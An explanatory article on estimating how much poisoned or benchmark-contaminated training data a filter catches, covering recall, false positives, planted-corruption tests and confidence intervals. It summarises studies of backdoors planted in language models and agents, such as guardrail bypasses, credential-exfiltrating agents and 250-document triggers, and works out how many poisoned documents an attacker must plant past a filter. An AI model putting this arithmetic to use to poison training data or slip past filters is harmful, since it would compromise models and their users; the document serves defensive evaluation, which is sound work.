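# Measuring how much poisoned or contaminated data a training-data filter catches

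## What training-data filters do and why their recall is hard to know

A training-data filter removes suspect examples from a dataset before a developer trains a machine-learning model on it. Developers use filters because most of their data comes from sources they do not control, such as crawled web pages, public code, outside suppliers, and the output of other models. A corruption is any training example that should not be there, and it can be either poison or contamination. Poison is an example that somebody placed or altered to make the trained model behave differently. Contamination is training data that contains test questions or close derivatives of them, so that the model's test scores overstate its ability.

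A filter's recall is the share of all corruptions that it removes. Security papers often call this the true positive rate. A developer would like to know a filter's recall before trusting it, but cannot learn it just by running the filter.

### Poison, contamination and where they come from

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" poisoned a model in 2025 by putting malicious text in public GitHub repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The model had acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces the idea to 2017,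 when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into the class the researchers wanted.

Other poison works without a trigger, and may degrade the model on every input or change its answers on only a few. In all these cases, the attack success rate measures how often the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker intended. High filter recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because a filter can remove most of the poison and still leave enough for the attack to work.

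In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found contamination in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function for the same task with different variable names and a different method. They also found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, copied word for word into a dataset for Olmo's reinforcement learning, a mistake the Olmo team has since fixed.

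What counts as contamination is partly a matter of definition. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists the verbatim test question, a paraphrase of it, the source document behind it and later discussion of the benchmark, all of which inflate scores to different degrees. A paraphrase is clearly a close derivative, but an encyclopedia article that someone used to write a question is harder to classify. Whoever measures recall has to decide beforehand whether to count such articles, because the decision changes how many contaminated items there are to find.

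Outsiders can get data into a training set by publishing it online. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a web crawler will collect poisoned data without its operator knowing. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset of captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the dataset still pointed to.

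Suppliers can poison training data more directly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines backdoored training data that a supplier offers as a way to raise a benchmark score. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks at poison from crowdsourced contributors to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Insiders can tamper with private datasets that outsiders never touch. Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks may succeed more often, since an insider can study the filter and write poison that gets past it.

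Much contamination is accidental. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open-source language models, lists three sources: web pages that quote test questions, synthetic data that developers build from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include their own test portions. Accidental contamination isn't designed to get past a filter, whereas an attacker has good reason to design poisoned data that way.

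### How filters work

The simplest filters match strings by looking for an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or word fragments (tokens), that a training document shares with a test question. *K2-Horizon* describes a filter that searched for shared runs of 8 tokens, extended each match token by token, and removed every document that scored at or above a threshold of 0.85. *MiST* (2026), on language models for cybersecurity, describes a stricter setting in which a single shared 13-gram is enough to remove an example. That setting removed about 3.78% of the candidate examples. Most of these were synthetic texts about catalogued vulnerabilities and attack techniques, which sometimes mention the same identifiers as the test prompts, so some were probably harmless. String matching also misses questions that have been paraphrased or translated, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges.

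Anomaly detection usually works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to examples so that similar examples get similar lists. The filter removes examples that lie far from the rest, or sorts the data into clusters and removes a suspicious one. The rationale, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that poison typically differs from data no adversary controls. When it does, the filter can work very well. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), the filter removed over 98% of the poison in most scenarios and never more than 8% of the clean data. Clustering can also remove clean examples when there is no poison to find. *GradSentry* (2026) reports tests of two clustering filters on poison-free datasets, and on several of them both filters removed more clean examples than the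 paper's own method did.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort documents, for instance into high and low quality. *Winter Soldier* (2025) ran one from Nvidia on its own poison, which was written for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The classifier rated every piece low quality, but this was an easy case because no effort had been made to disguise the poison. Han and colleagues instead compare each image with a small set that an expert has verified, some clean and some poisoned. In tests of triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, their filter found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images, a recall of 96% or more, and the attack success rate stayed at or below 5%.

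Language-model judges read an example with instructions and return a verdict. They can recognise a paraphrase that shares no wording with the original, but they take far more compute per example than a string search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a paper on two Nvidia models, therefore uses n-grams and embeddings to shortlist pairs of a training sample and a test question, and passes only those pairs to the judge. The judge labels each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or the method, or harmless. The pipeline then removes the severe cases, which came to 20,671 samples, around 0.09% of the post-training data. The recall of such a pipeline cannot exceed that of its search step, because the judge never receives the corrupted examples that the search misses.

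Many of these filters evaluate each example on its own. A quality classifier gives a web page the same score whatever else is in the dataset, and a string matcher compares the page only with the benchmark. Outlier detection and clustering need many examples at once, because an example is unusual only relative to others. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses the term dataset-level for filters that use many samples to decide what to remove, such as one that compares word counts in the suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset.

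The recall of a dataset-level filter can depend on how much corruption the data holds. Vassilev and colleagues note that data sanitization, the security field's name for this kind of filtering, works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data. A filter tested on 5,000 corruptions may therefore show higher recall than it would on 50.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

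Suppose that 100 corruptions sit in a dataset of 100,000 examples. A filter removes 80 of them, and 1,000 clean examples as well.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean examples | 1,000 | 98,900 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 98,920 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of corruptions that the filter removes (80 / 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes (1,000 / 99,900, or about 1.0%). Precision is the share of removed examples that are corruptions (80 / 1,080, or 7.4%).

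The filter's precision is only 7.4% mostly because corruptions are rare. Clean examples outnumber them 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate on clean data removes far more clean examples than the 100 corruptions there are to catch. A developer with plenty of data may not mind losing those clean examples. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this filter sorts 98.98% of the examples correctly, while a filter that removes nothing scores 99.9%.

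Loosening a filter's threshold, so that it removes data on weaker evidence, tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate. A filter that removes everything has 100% recall and a 100% false positive rate. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate. Even a filter that discards 10% of the data at random, like the control condition in *Phantom Transfer*, has an expected recall of 10%.

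*TraceGuard* (2026) reports both recall and false positive rate for several filters on 19 poisoned datasets. The paper's own method averaged 98.4% recall at a false positive rate of 5.4%. The best of the other filters averaged 46.9% recall at a false positive rate of 23.0%, only about twice the recall of random removal at that rate. Another convention is to limit the false positive rate in advance. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports the recall each filter reaches while removing at most 5% of clean examples.

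### The missing denominator

On real data, a developer can estimate precision by having people inspect a sample of the 1,080 examples that the filter in the example removed and count the corruptions. If corruptions are rare, the developer can also estimate the false positive rate, because the number of clean examples is then close to the size of the dataset. Recall is harder to estimate because its denominator includes the 20 corruptions that the filter kept, which are unmarked among 98,920 examples. If the filter had missed 720 corruptions instead of 20, its recall would be 10%, but the developer would see the same 1,080 removals with the same 80 corruptions among them.

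Inspecting a random sample of what the filter kept gives only a rough idea of its recall. If 20 corruptions remain, a sample of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none. Finding none is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as 296 missed corruptions, and so with a recall as low as 21%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but only if inspectors can recognise corruptions. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned examples whose content an attacker had slightly altered and whose labels were intact.

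The developer may not know whether the dataset contains any poison. *GradSentry* points out that recall is undefined on a dataset without poison, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

A dataset can contain many more corruptions than a filter finds. *FLUX* (2026) describes an n-gram filter that flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, and reports a contamination rate of roughly 4 in a million. That rate covers only the exact and near-exact copies that this filter could find. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings and a language-model judge to search the Olmo 3 data for items that match a test question in content but not in wording. When they ran standard contamination filters on the confirmed matches, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

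Even this 6.5% has an incomplete denominator. In a manual check, the judge missed 30.4% of one category of duplicates, and the search excluded everything below a similarity cut-off, so the authors call their counts lower bounds. A more sensitive detector finds more of the missing corruptions, but its own recall is just as hard to know.

To measure recall against a known total, testers usually add corruptions to the data themselves, record them, and count how many the filter removes. The share removed is the planted recall. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a version of this, canary testing, to check whether someone has compromised a filter. Planted recall is easy to compute, but it covers only the corruptions that the tester thought to plant. The developer cares about native corruptions, which the tester did not plant and cannot identify in advance. Estimating recall on native corruptions from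 planted recall therefore requires an argument that connects the two. For poison, the estimate may also fail if an adversary knows the filter and designs examples to pass it.

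## How high recall has to be

Before testing a filter, a developer should decide how much recall is enough. For poison, the recall needed depends on how many poisoned examples must get past the filter for an attack to work and how many an attacker could plant. Contamination needs a separate calculation because its harm builds up gradually.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to poison, because the attacker would have to write more as the corpus grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by fixing the number of poisoned documents and varying the amount of clean data.

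The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

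The poison taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how improbable its words are) with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so diluting the poison more than twentyfold did not stop the attack. In fine-tuning, too, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

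*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can learn new features, it develops a detector for the trigger. The trigger strength the attacker needs then grows as the fourth root of the dilution, instead of the square root as it would otherwise. Diluting the poison 10,000 times therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times.

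Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. The study did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

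In most later fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage, but the number needed varied widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in one with 7 billion. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues needed far more to make an agent (a model that carries out actions on a computer) send away its user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, with attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7% across four runs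 that had the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples.

Planting a backdoor in an agent through pretraining also appears to take more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens that included 2,500 poisoned documents, then turned it into an agent with clean data. The agent ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This was a single run, so the figure is rough. The count of 250 is best treated as a planning figure for simple pretraining backdoors. A developer worried about another behaviour needs a separate count for it.

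### What the attacker has to plant

Suppose an attack requires *k* poisoned documents to survive the filter, and the filter removes each poisoned document independently with probability *r*, its recall. If the attacker plants *n* documents, *n*(1 − *r*) survive on average, so the attacker must plant about *k*/(1 − *r*) for *k* to survive.

| Recall | Documents planted for 250 to survive |
|---|---|
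| 0% | 250 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

The number of poisoned documents an attacker must plant depends on the share that the filter misses. Raising recall from 99% to 99.9% cuts the misses to a tenth, so the attacker must plant ten times as many documents to get the same number through on average. An attacker who plants 25,000 documents against 99% recall gets 250 through on average, but has only about an even chance of getting at least that many through. Planting roughly 11% more raises the chance to 95%.

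A developer can run the calculation backwards to set a recall target. If an attacker could plant at most *n* documents, recall has to exceed 1 − *k*/*n*. For an attacker with 100,000 documents and a *k* of 250, that is 99.75%. Since Souly and colleagues found that attacks with 100 documents failed, a cautious developer might let the filter miss at most 100, which raises the target to 99.9%. If the attacker could plant only 1,000 documents, the same limit of 100 would require 90% recall.

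Estimating *n* is the hard part. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the posting and ran the pages through the public curation pipeline behind the Olmo 3 data. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. The product is a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. Getting 250 documents in would take around 190,000 attempts, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. If the developer added a poison filter with 99% recall, and its decisions were independent of the earlier steps, the attacker would need about 19 million attempts.

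### The calculation in tokens, and its assumptions

Banerjee and Aarne do the same calculation in tokens for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (20 per parameter). They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough for a backdoor. If the filter has 99.9% recall, the attacker must plant 1,000 times as much, which is 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. At 99% recall, 29 million tokens are enough.

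The document length looks too low. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which raises the 99.9% figure to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus. This correction does not change the argument much. But the percentage can mislead, since it is tiny mainly because the corpus is enormous. The attacker still has to get 250,000 documents into the training data, and Anthropic regards getting data included as the attacker's main obstacle.

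The calculation also assumes that the filter removes each document independently. Poisoned documents written from one template resemble one another, so a filter may remove nearly all of them or nearly none. If an attacker plants exactly 250 documents and the filter has 99% recall, the chance that all 250 survive is practically zero when removals are independent. But if all 250 come from one template, and the filter catches every document from 99 templates in 100 and none from the other, the chance is 1%. Average recall is the same in both cases, so a developer also needs to know whether the misses cluster.

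A single recall figure also averages over kinds of poison, some of which are harder to catch than others. A filter with 99% recall overall may catch only half of one kind, and an attacker using that kind would need to plant 500 documents rather than 25,000.

The count *k* also varies, and the number of poisoned examples an attacker must insert is proportional to it. At 99% recall, the attacker must insert 1,500 examples for a backdoor that needs 15, and 100,000 for one that needs 1,000. Even for a given set of poisoned examples, *k* can depend on the clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples which failed to produce a backdoor alone could produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model identify the trigger as the feature that mattered. A value of *k* measured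 on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

Some attacks have no sharp threshold. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the agent ran the attacker's command on 20.0% of triggered prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, and on 0.8% when it made up 0.01%. A filter that removed a random 90% of the poison would have lowered the dose from 0.1% to 0.01%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, but these results support a lower requirement. However, they come from single runs with the weaker of two triggers. The stronger trigger reached 92.7% at the 0.1% dose, and the researchers did not test it at lower doses. Its success at the 0.1% dose rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, so a recall target set on a small model may be too lenient for a large one.

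For other kinds of harm, the percentage of poison matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that general damage to a model's language ability, as opposed to a backdoor, follows an approximate power law in the poison rate. At least one targeted attack also depends on the percentage and not the count. In such cases, the developer should work out a tolerable poison rate and set recall high enough to bring the expected rate after filtering below it.

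### The cost in clean data

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that their calculation assumes no false positives. Suppose instead that a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a billion documents, 250 of which are poisoned. It removes about 248 poisoned documents and about ten million clean ones. Its precision is about 0.0025%, or one poisoned document in every 40,000 removed.

This rules out checking the removals by hand. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4 million for half of the removed documents to be poison. Even with 25,000 poisoned documents in the corpus, the same filter's precision would be only about 0.25%.

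Losing 1% of the corpus matters more if the lost text is all of one kind, such as security writing that resembles an attack, because the model then learns less about that subject. Losses also add up across filters, so ten filters that each remove a different 1% of the clean data together remove 10%.

In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the curation filters, which were not designed to find poison, removed 94.5% of the documents with inserted comments and 92.8% of the documents that kept their original comments. Most of the apparent recall therefore came from discarding pages with comments in general. A recall target should also cap the false positive rate on the kinds of clean text most important to the model.

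### Why contamination needs a different target

A backdoor may fail with 100 poisoned documents but work with 250. Contamination usually has no such threshold, because one leaked question mostly affects the model's answer to that question. If a share *c* of a test's questions has leaked, and the model's accuracy is *b* on leaked questions and *a* on the rest, leakage inflates the score by *c*(*b* − *a*). This assumes the leaked questions are no easier than the others.

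Suppose a model would score 60% on a 1,000-question test without any leakage, but 200 of the questions leak and it gets 95% of those right. Its score rises by 7 points, to 67%. A filter that keeps 90% of the leaked questions out of training reduces the inflation to 0.7 points, which is less than the test's sampling error of about 1.5 points. If the developer can tolerate one point of inflation, recall of about 86% is enough. The same recall would be poor protection against a backdoor, because an attacker who needs 250 documents to reach the training data would only have to plant about 1,800.

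*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes a correction that also works question by question, recomputing the score with every leaked question marked wrong. In the example, this gives 48% before filtering and 58.8% afterwards. This is too harsh, because the model would have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak, but it gives a lower limit on the score when the list of leaked questions is complete.

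Experiments with deliberate leaks can provide the formula's estimate of how much a leak raises accuracy. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed models that other researchers had fine-tuned on test questions. They measured how much better each model did on the original wording than on a paraphrase, then subtracted the same gap for a clean model. The difference was 6.2 percentage points after a single pass through the test questions and 18.7 points in the standard leakage condition. This method may understate the effect, because Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that exposure to a task also raised accuracy on reworded versions of it.

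How much score inflation is tolerable depends on how the score will be used. Xiao and Cheng found that 47 public models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions, with a correlation of 0.997, because contamination had raised their scores by similar amounts. A developer checking whether a model passes a fixed threshold needs a stricter recall target than one only comparing models with similar contamination.

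A recall target for contamination should specify whether it counts documents or test questions, because the same question can appear in many documents. If a question appears in ten documents and a filter removes each independently with probability 90%, there is only a 35% chance that it removes all ten and the model never sees the question. Removing most of the copies still helps. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose with the number of copies of the test in the pretraining data, most sharply at around 100 copies.

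## Planting known corruptions and computing recall

Planting known corruptions can show whether a filter meets its recall target. Recall is simple to calculate, but small choices in the test's set-up can change the result by many percentage points.

### The procedure

The tester first freezes the filter, including its threshold and the part of each example that it reads. Such settings can affect how much poison a filter catches. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports tests of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on known poison, with different parts of the training examples as input. Most configurations caught no poison, while the best caught 40%. A tester who tries many configurations and keeps the best one should measure its recall again on newly planted corruptions, because its high score may be partly luck.

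The developer next chooses a base dataset in which to plant the corruptions. It should resemble the data that the filter will screen in use and contain as few corruptions of its own as possible. These aims conflict, since raw web text is realistic but may already contain corruptions. To avoid existing contamination, the developer can use text collected before the test questions existed. No cut-off date rules out poison, so to avoid that the developer has to rely on sources it trusts.

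The tester then decides which types of corruption to plant and how many examples of each. Each type needs enough planted examples for its own recall estimate, because overall recall depends on the mix of types. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 leaked test questions of four types and a contamination filter removes 960 of them, for an overall recall of 96%.

| Type of plant | Planted | Removed | Planted recall |
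|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| Copies with new formatting | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| Copies with reordered answer options | 250 | 248 | 99.2% |
| Paraphrases | 250 | 212 | 84.8% |
| All types | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

The same filter would have scored about 85% if the tester had planted only paraphrases, and 100% if the tester had planted only exact copies.

The plants go in at random positions, with the same kind of metadata as the documents around them, so that the filter cannot recognise them by file name or date. A private register records each plant's identifier, position, type, template and author (a person or a model). The people who build the filter should not see the register, or they may end up tuning the filter to it.

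The tester then runs the whole pipeline, because steps other than the filter also remove data. Graf and colleagues also applied HALFLIFE, the method behind their estimate for web comments, to automatically placed advertisements and concluded that these are unlikely to reach a training corpus. The tester should record in the register which step removed each plant. If text extraction and deduplication remove 600 of 1,000 plants, and the filter catches 380 of the remaining 400, the pipeline's recall is 98% but the filter's is 95%.

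A filter may also remove a plant for reasons unrelated to its corruption. To check this, the tester can plant a clean counterpart of each corruption and compare the two removal rates. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) makes this comparison for three published sets of poison, aimed at a text classifier, a code-completion model and a safety-trained language model. Across several curation pipelines and a sequence of individual filters, the survival rates of poison and clean text never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In one pipeline, the poison for the safety-trained model survived more often than its clean counterpart. In the individual filters, the survival rate of poisoned reviews with a rare-word trigger was 3.4 points lower than that of clean reviews, but the whole difference came from a perplexity filter that published pipelines leave out. If such a pipeline removed 90% of the planted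 poison, it would also remove most of the clean counterparts, so the 90% would mainly reflect how the pipeline treats that kind of text.

To measure false positives, the tester runs the filter on the base dataset without any plants and counts the removals. If the filter evaluates each example independently, this count equals the number of base documents removed in the planted run. The two counts can differ for a dataset-level filter, so the tester should report both. The filter in *TraceGuard* also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison. The paper includes controls that remove the same number of examples, to distinguish the effect of which examples are removed from the effect of how many are removed.

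Finally, the tester uses the register to delete the surviving plants before anyone trains on the data. At 96% recall, 40 of 1,000 plants survive, which is enough to install some backdoors during fine-tuning. Pipelines can split or reformat documents, so the tester should search for the text of the plants as well as their identifiers, and check that every survivor turns up. Running the test on a copy of the data that nobody will train on is safer still. The tester can also give planted backdoors a random trigger and a harmless behaviour, which limits the damage if one gets through.

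### How many plants a claim needs

Another 1,000 plants of the same types would probably give a recall slightly above or below 96%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the planted recall, *n* is the number of plants, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 960 catches in 1,000, the interval is 94.6% to 97.0%. For the paraphrases alone, with 212 catches in 250, it is 79.8% to 88.7%. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives similar results in the first case but breaks down when the filter catches everything. It then gives an interval of zero width at 100%, however few plants there were.

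If the filter catches all *n* planted corruptions, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on its miss rate. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* plants is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no misses can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of at least 99.9% recall at that confidence level requires about 3,000 independent plants with no misses. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

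| Recall to demonstrate | Plants needed with no misses (approximate) | Plants needed with one miss (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 50 |
| 99% | 300 | 475 |
| 99.75% | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

Even a good filter can fail such a test. If its true recall is exactly 99.9%, it has a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 plants. To have an 80% chance, it would need recall of about 99.993%. The tester should therefore plan for a few misses and decide in advance how many plants to use. Adding plants after a disappointing result and stopping when the figure looks good makes the stated confidence level wrong.

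These formulas assume that the filter's results on different plants are independent. Plants from the same template usually violate this assumption, as does poison from a single template. The design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, measures the resulting loss of information, where *b* is the number of plants per template and ρ is the correlation between results for plants from the same template. Dividing the number of plants by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

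Suppose the 1,000 plants came from 10 templates, with 100 plants each and a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, and the effective sample is about 20. With 96% recall, the Wilson interval now runs from about 78% to 99%. Increasing the number of plants to 10,000 with the same 10 templates would still give an effective sample of about 20. If the tester wrote 500 templates and made two plants from each, the design effect would be 1.5 and the effective sample about 667.

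The tester can estimate the correlation from how much recall varies between templates, although 10 templates give only a rough estimate. If the filter catches every plant, there is no variation to measure, so the cautious choice is to count each template as a single plant. A claim of 99.9% recall then requires about 3,000 templates. A language model can easily write that many variations, but they may have more in common than their wording suggests.

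### Errors in the set-up

Native corruptions in the base dataset inflate the measured false positive rate. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 clean documents from a base of one million, so its true false positive rate is about 0.1%. If it also removes 500 native corruptions, the tester will mistake them for clean documents and record a rate of 0.15%. Reading a sample of the removed base documents exposes this error, because about a third of them will be real corruptions. With a dataset-level filter, native corruptions may also affect planted recall, for example by forming a cluster with the plants.

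Planted recall can also look too high when the developer trains the filter on text from the same language model that later writes the plants. The filter may then detect the model's style instead of the corruption. If it does, recall will drop when a different model or a person writes the plants, and the filter will tend to remove clean documents written by the first model. A tester can check for both signs by adding plants from a second author and clean documents from the first model.

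Near-duplicate plants widen the interval and can also bias the estimate. Many pipelines delete near-duplicates before any corruption filter runs, so deduplication may remove most of the plants, though it would not remove a native corruption that appears only once. The register shows this when it lists deduplication as the step that removed them. Another sign is recall close to either 0% or 100% for each template.

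A tester can guarantee 100% recall on planted corruptions by lowering the threshold until it is just below the score of the least suspicious plant. Recall on new plants will be lower. If the *n* original plants are independent, a new one of the same kind has a 1 in (*n* + 1) chance of scoring below all of them, which is about 1% for 100 plants. If the 100 plants came from 10 templates and each template's plants score almost alike, the chance for a plant from a new template is closer to 1 in 11. Testers can avoid overestimating recall in this way by choosing the threshold on one set of plants and measuring recall on another, with no template in both.

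Planted examples can change what a dataset-level filter learns. One of the six features in *TraceGuard* measures how common an example's most frequent short phrase is in the dataset. Planting 1,000 examples with the same phrase makes it more common, so each plant makes the others easier to find. The filter also ranks every example against the rest and sets its removal threshold from these rankings, so the plants may change which clean examples it removes.

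The number of plants in a run may itself affect recall. The tester can check by repeating the run with 50, 500 and 5,000 plants to see whether recall rises, and by comparing which base documents the filter removes with and without the plants. Some filters fail at low poison rates, so the number of plants per run should be close to what a real attacker could manage. Collecting 3,000 plants at 50 per run takes 60 runs. Plants in the same run may be caught or missed together, in which case the design effect applies to clustering by run as well as by template.

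### Auditing the retained data

Inspectors can audit a filter without planting corruptions by reading a random sample of the documents it kept and counting the corrupted ones. If 250 poisoned documents remain among a billion, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 400 chance of including even one. If the inspectors find none, the rule of three shows only that, with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of the retained data is poisoned, or 300,000 documents.

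A sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250. Reading them at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. Banerjee and Aarne point out that sampling and manual inspection get harder as datasets grow, because an attacker may need no more poison for a larger dataset.

Audits are more useful when the corruption is common. If one retained document in 1,000 contains a leaked test question, a random sample of 10,000 should include about 10 such documents. An audit can also uncover a type of corruption that the tester hadn't thought of planting.

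Inspectors can improve their chances of finding missed corruptions by reading more of the documents that scored just below the filter's threshold. To estimate the total, they have to weight each find to correct for how heavily they sampled that range of scores. This works if most missed corruptions are near the threshold. Poison that the filter scores like ordinary documents falls far below it, where the inspectors have read only a small share of the documents.

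### Labelled test sets

A developer can also test a filter on documents that people or models have labelled, provided those documents were not used to develop the filter. Several research groups have done this for filters that remove unwanted knowledge. The scoring works the same way, although these filters target neither poison nor contamination.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology text that might help someone develop a biological weapon. They started with 24,453 papers that experts had chosen as examples of such knowledge, along with 66,360 papers on general biology. Their first filter flagged any document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. On labelled documents, it had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%.

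Almost all the labelled documents were scientific papers, while the training data included every kind of web text. To add variety, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite each target paper three times, as a lecture transcript, an exam or an article. They kept all versions of a paper together in either the training or the test data, so the test contained no rewrites of training papers. The test's roughly 9,800 target documents came from only 2,444 papers, so far fewer of them were independent. Even if the filter caught either all or none of the versions of each paper, the 95% interval would be narrow, at 97.4% to 98.5%.

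The choice of documents is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the blocklist on a larger set, which included web documents labelled by a language model. They had drawn these web documents from ones the blocklist had already flagged, so it could hardly miss any of them. Recall rose slightly, to 98.21%, as one would expect if the blocklist caught all of the thousand or so new targets. The test therefore gives no information about dangerous web text with fewer than two blocked terms, which the blocklist would let through.

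False positive rates on a labelled set can also be misleading. The published figures imply that the blocklist flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the larger set, many of which were biology papers or web pages it had flagged before. In the pretraining data, the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of all documents.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar filter, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the clean documents by answering harmless science questions, and a version of it that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful documents by answering harmful questions. They scored their classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A prompted Claude 3.5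 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

F1 is a poor substitute for recall because it also depends on precision. An F1 score of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 92% to 100%. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had 98% recall on the first labelled set, but its F1 was only 0.73 because its precision was low. A developer who mainly wants to avoid misses could choose the wrong filter by comparing F1 scores.

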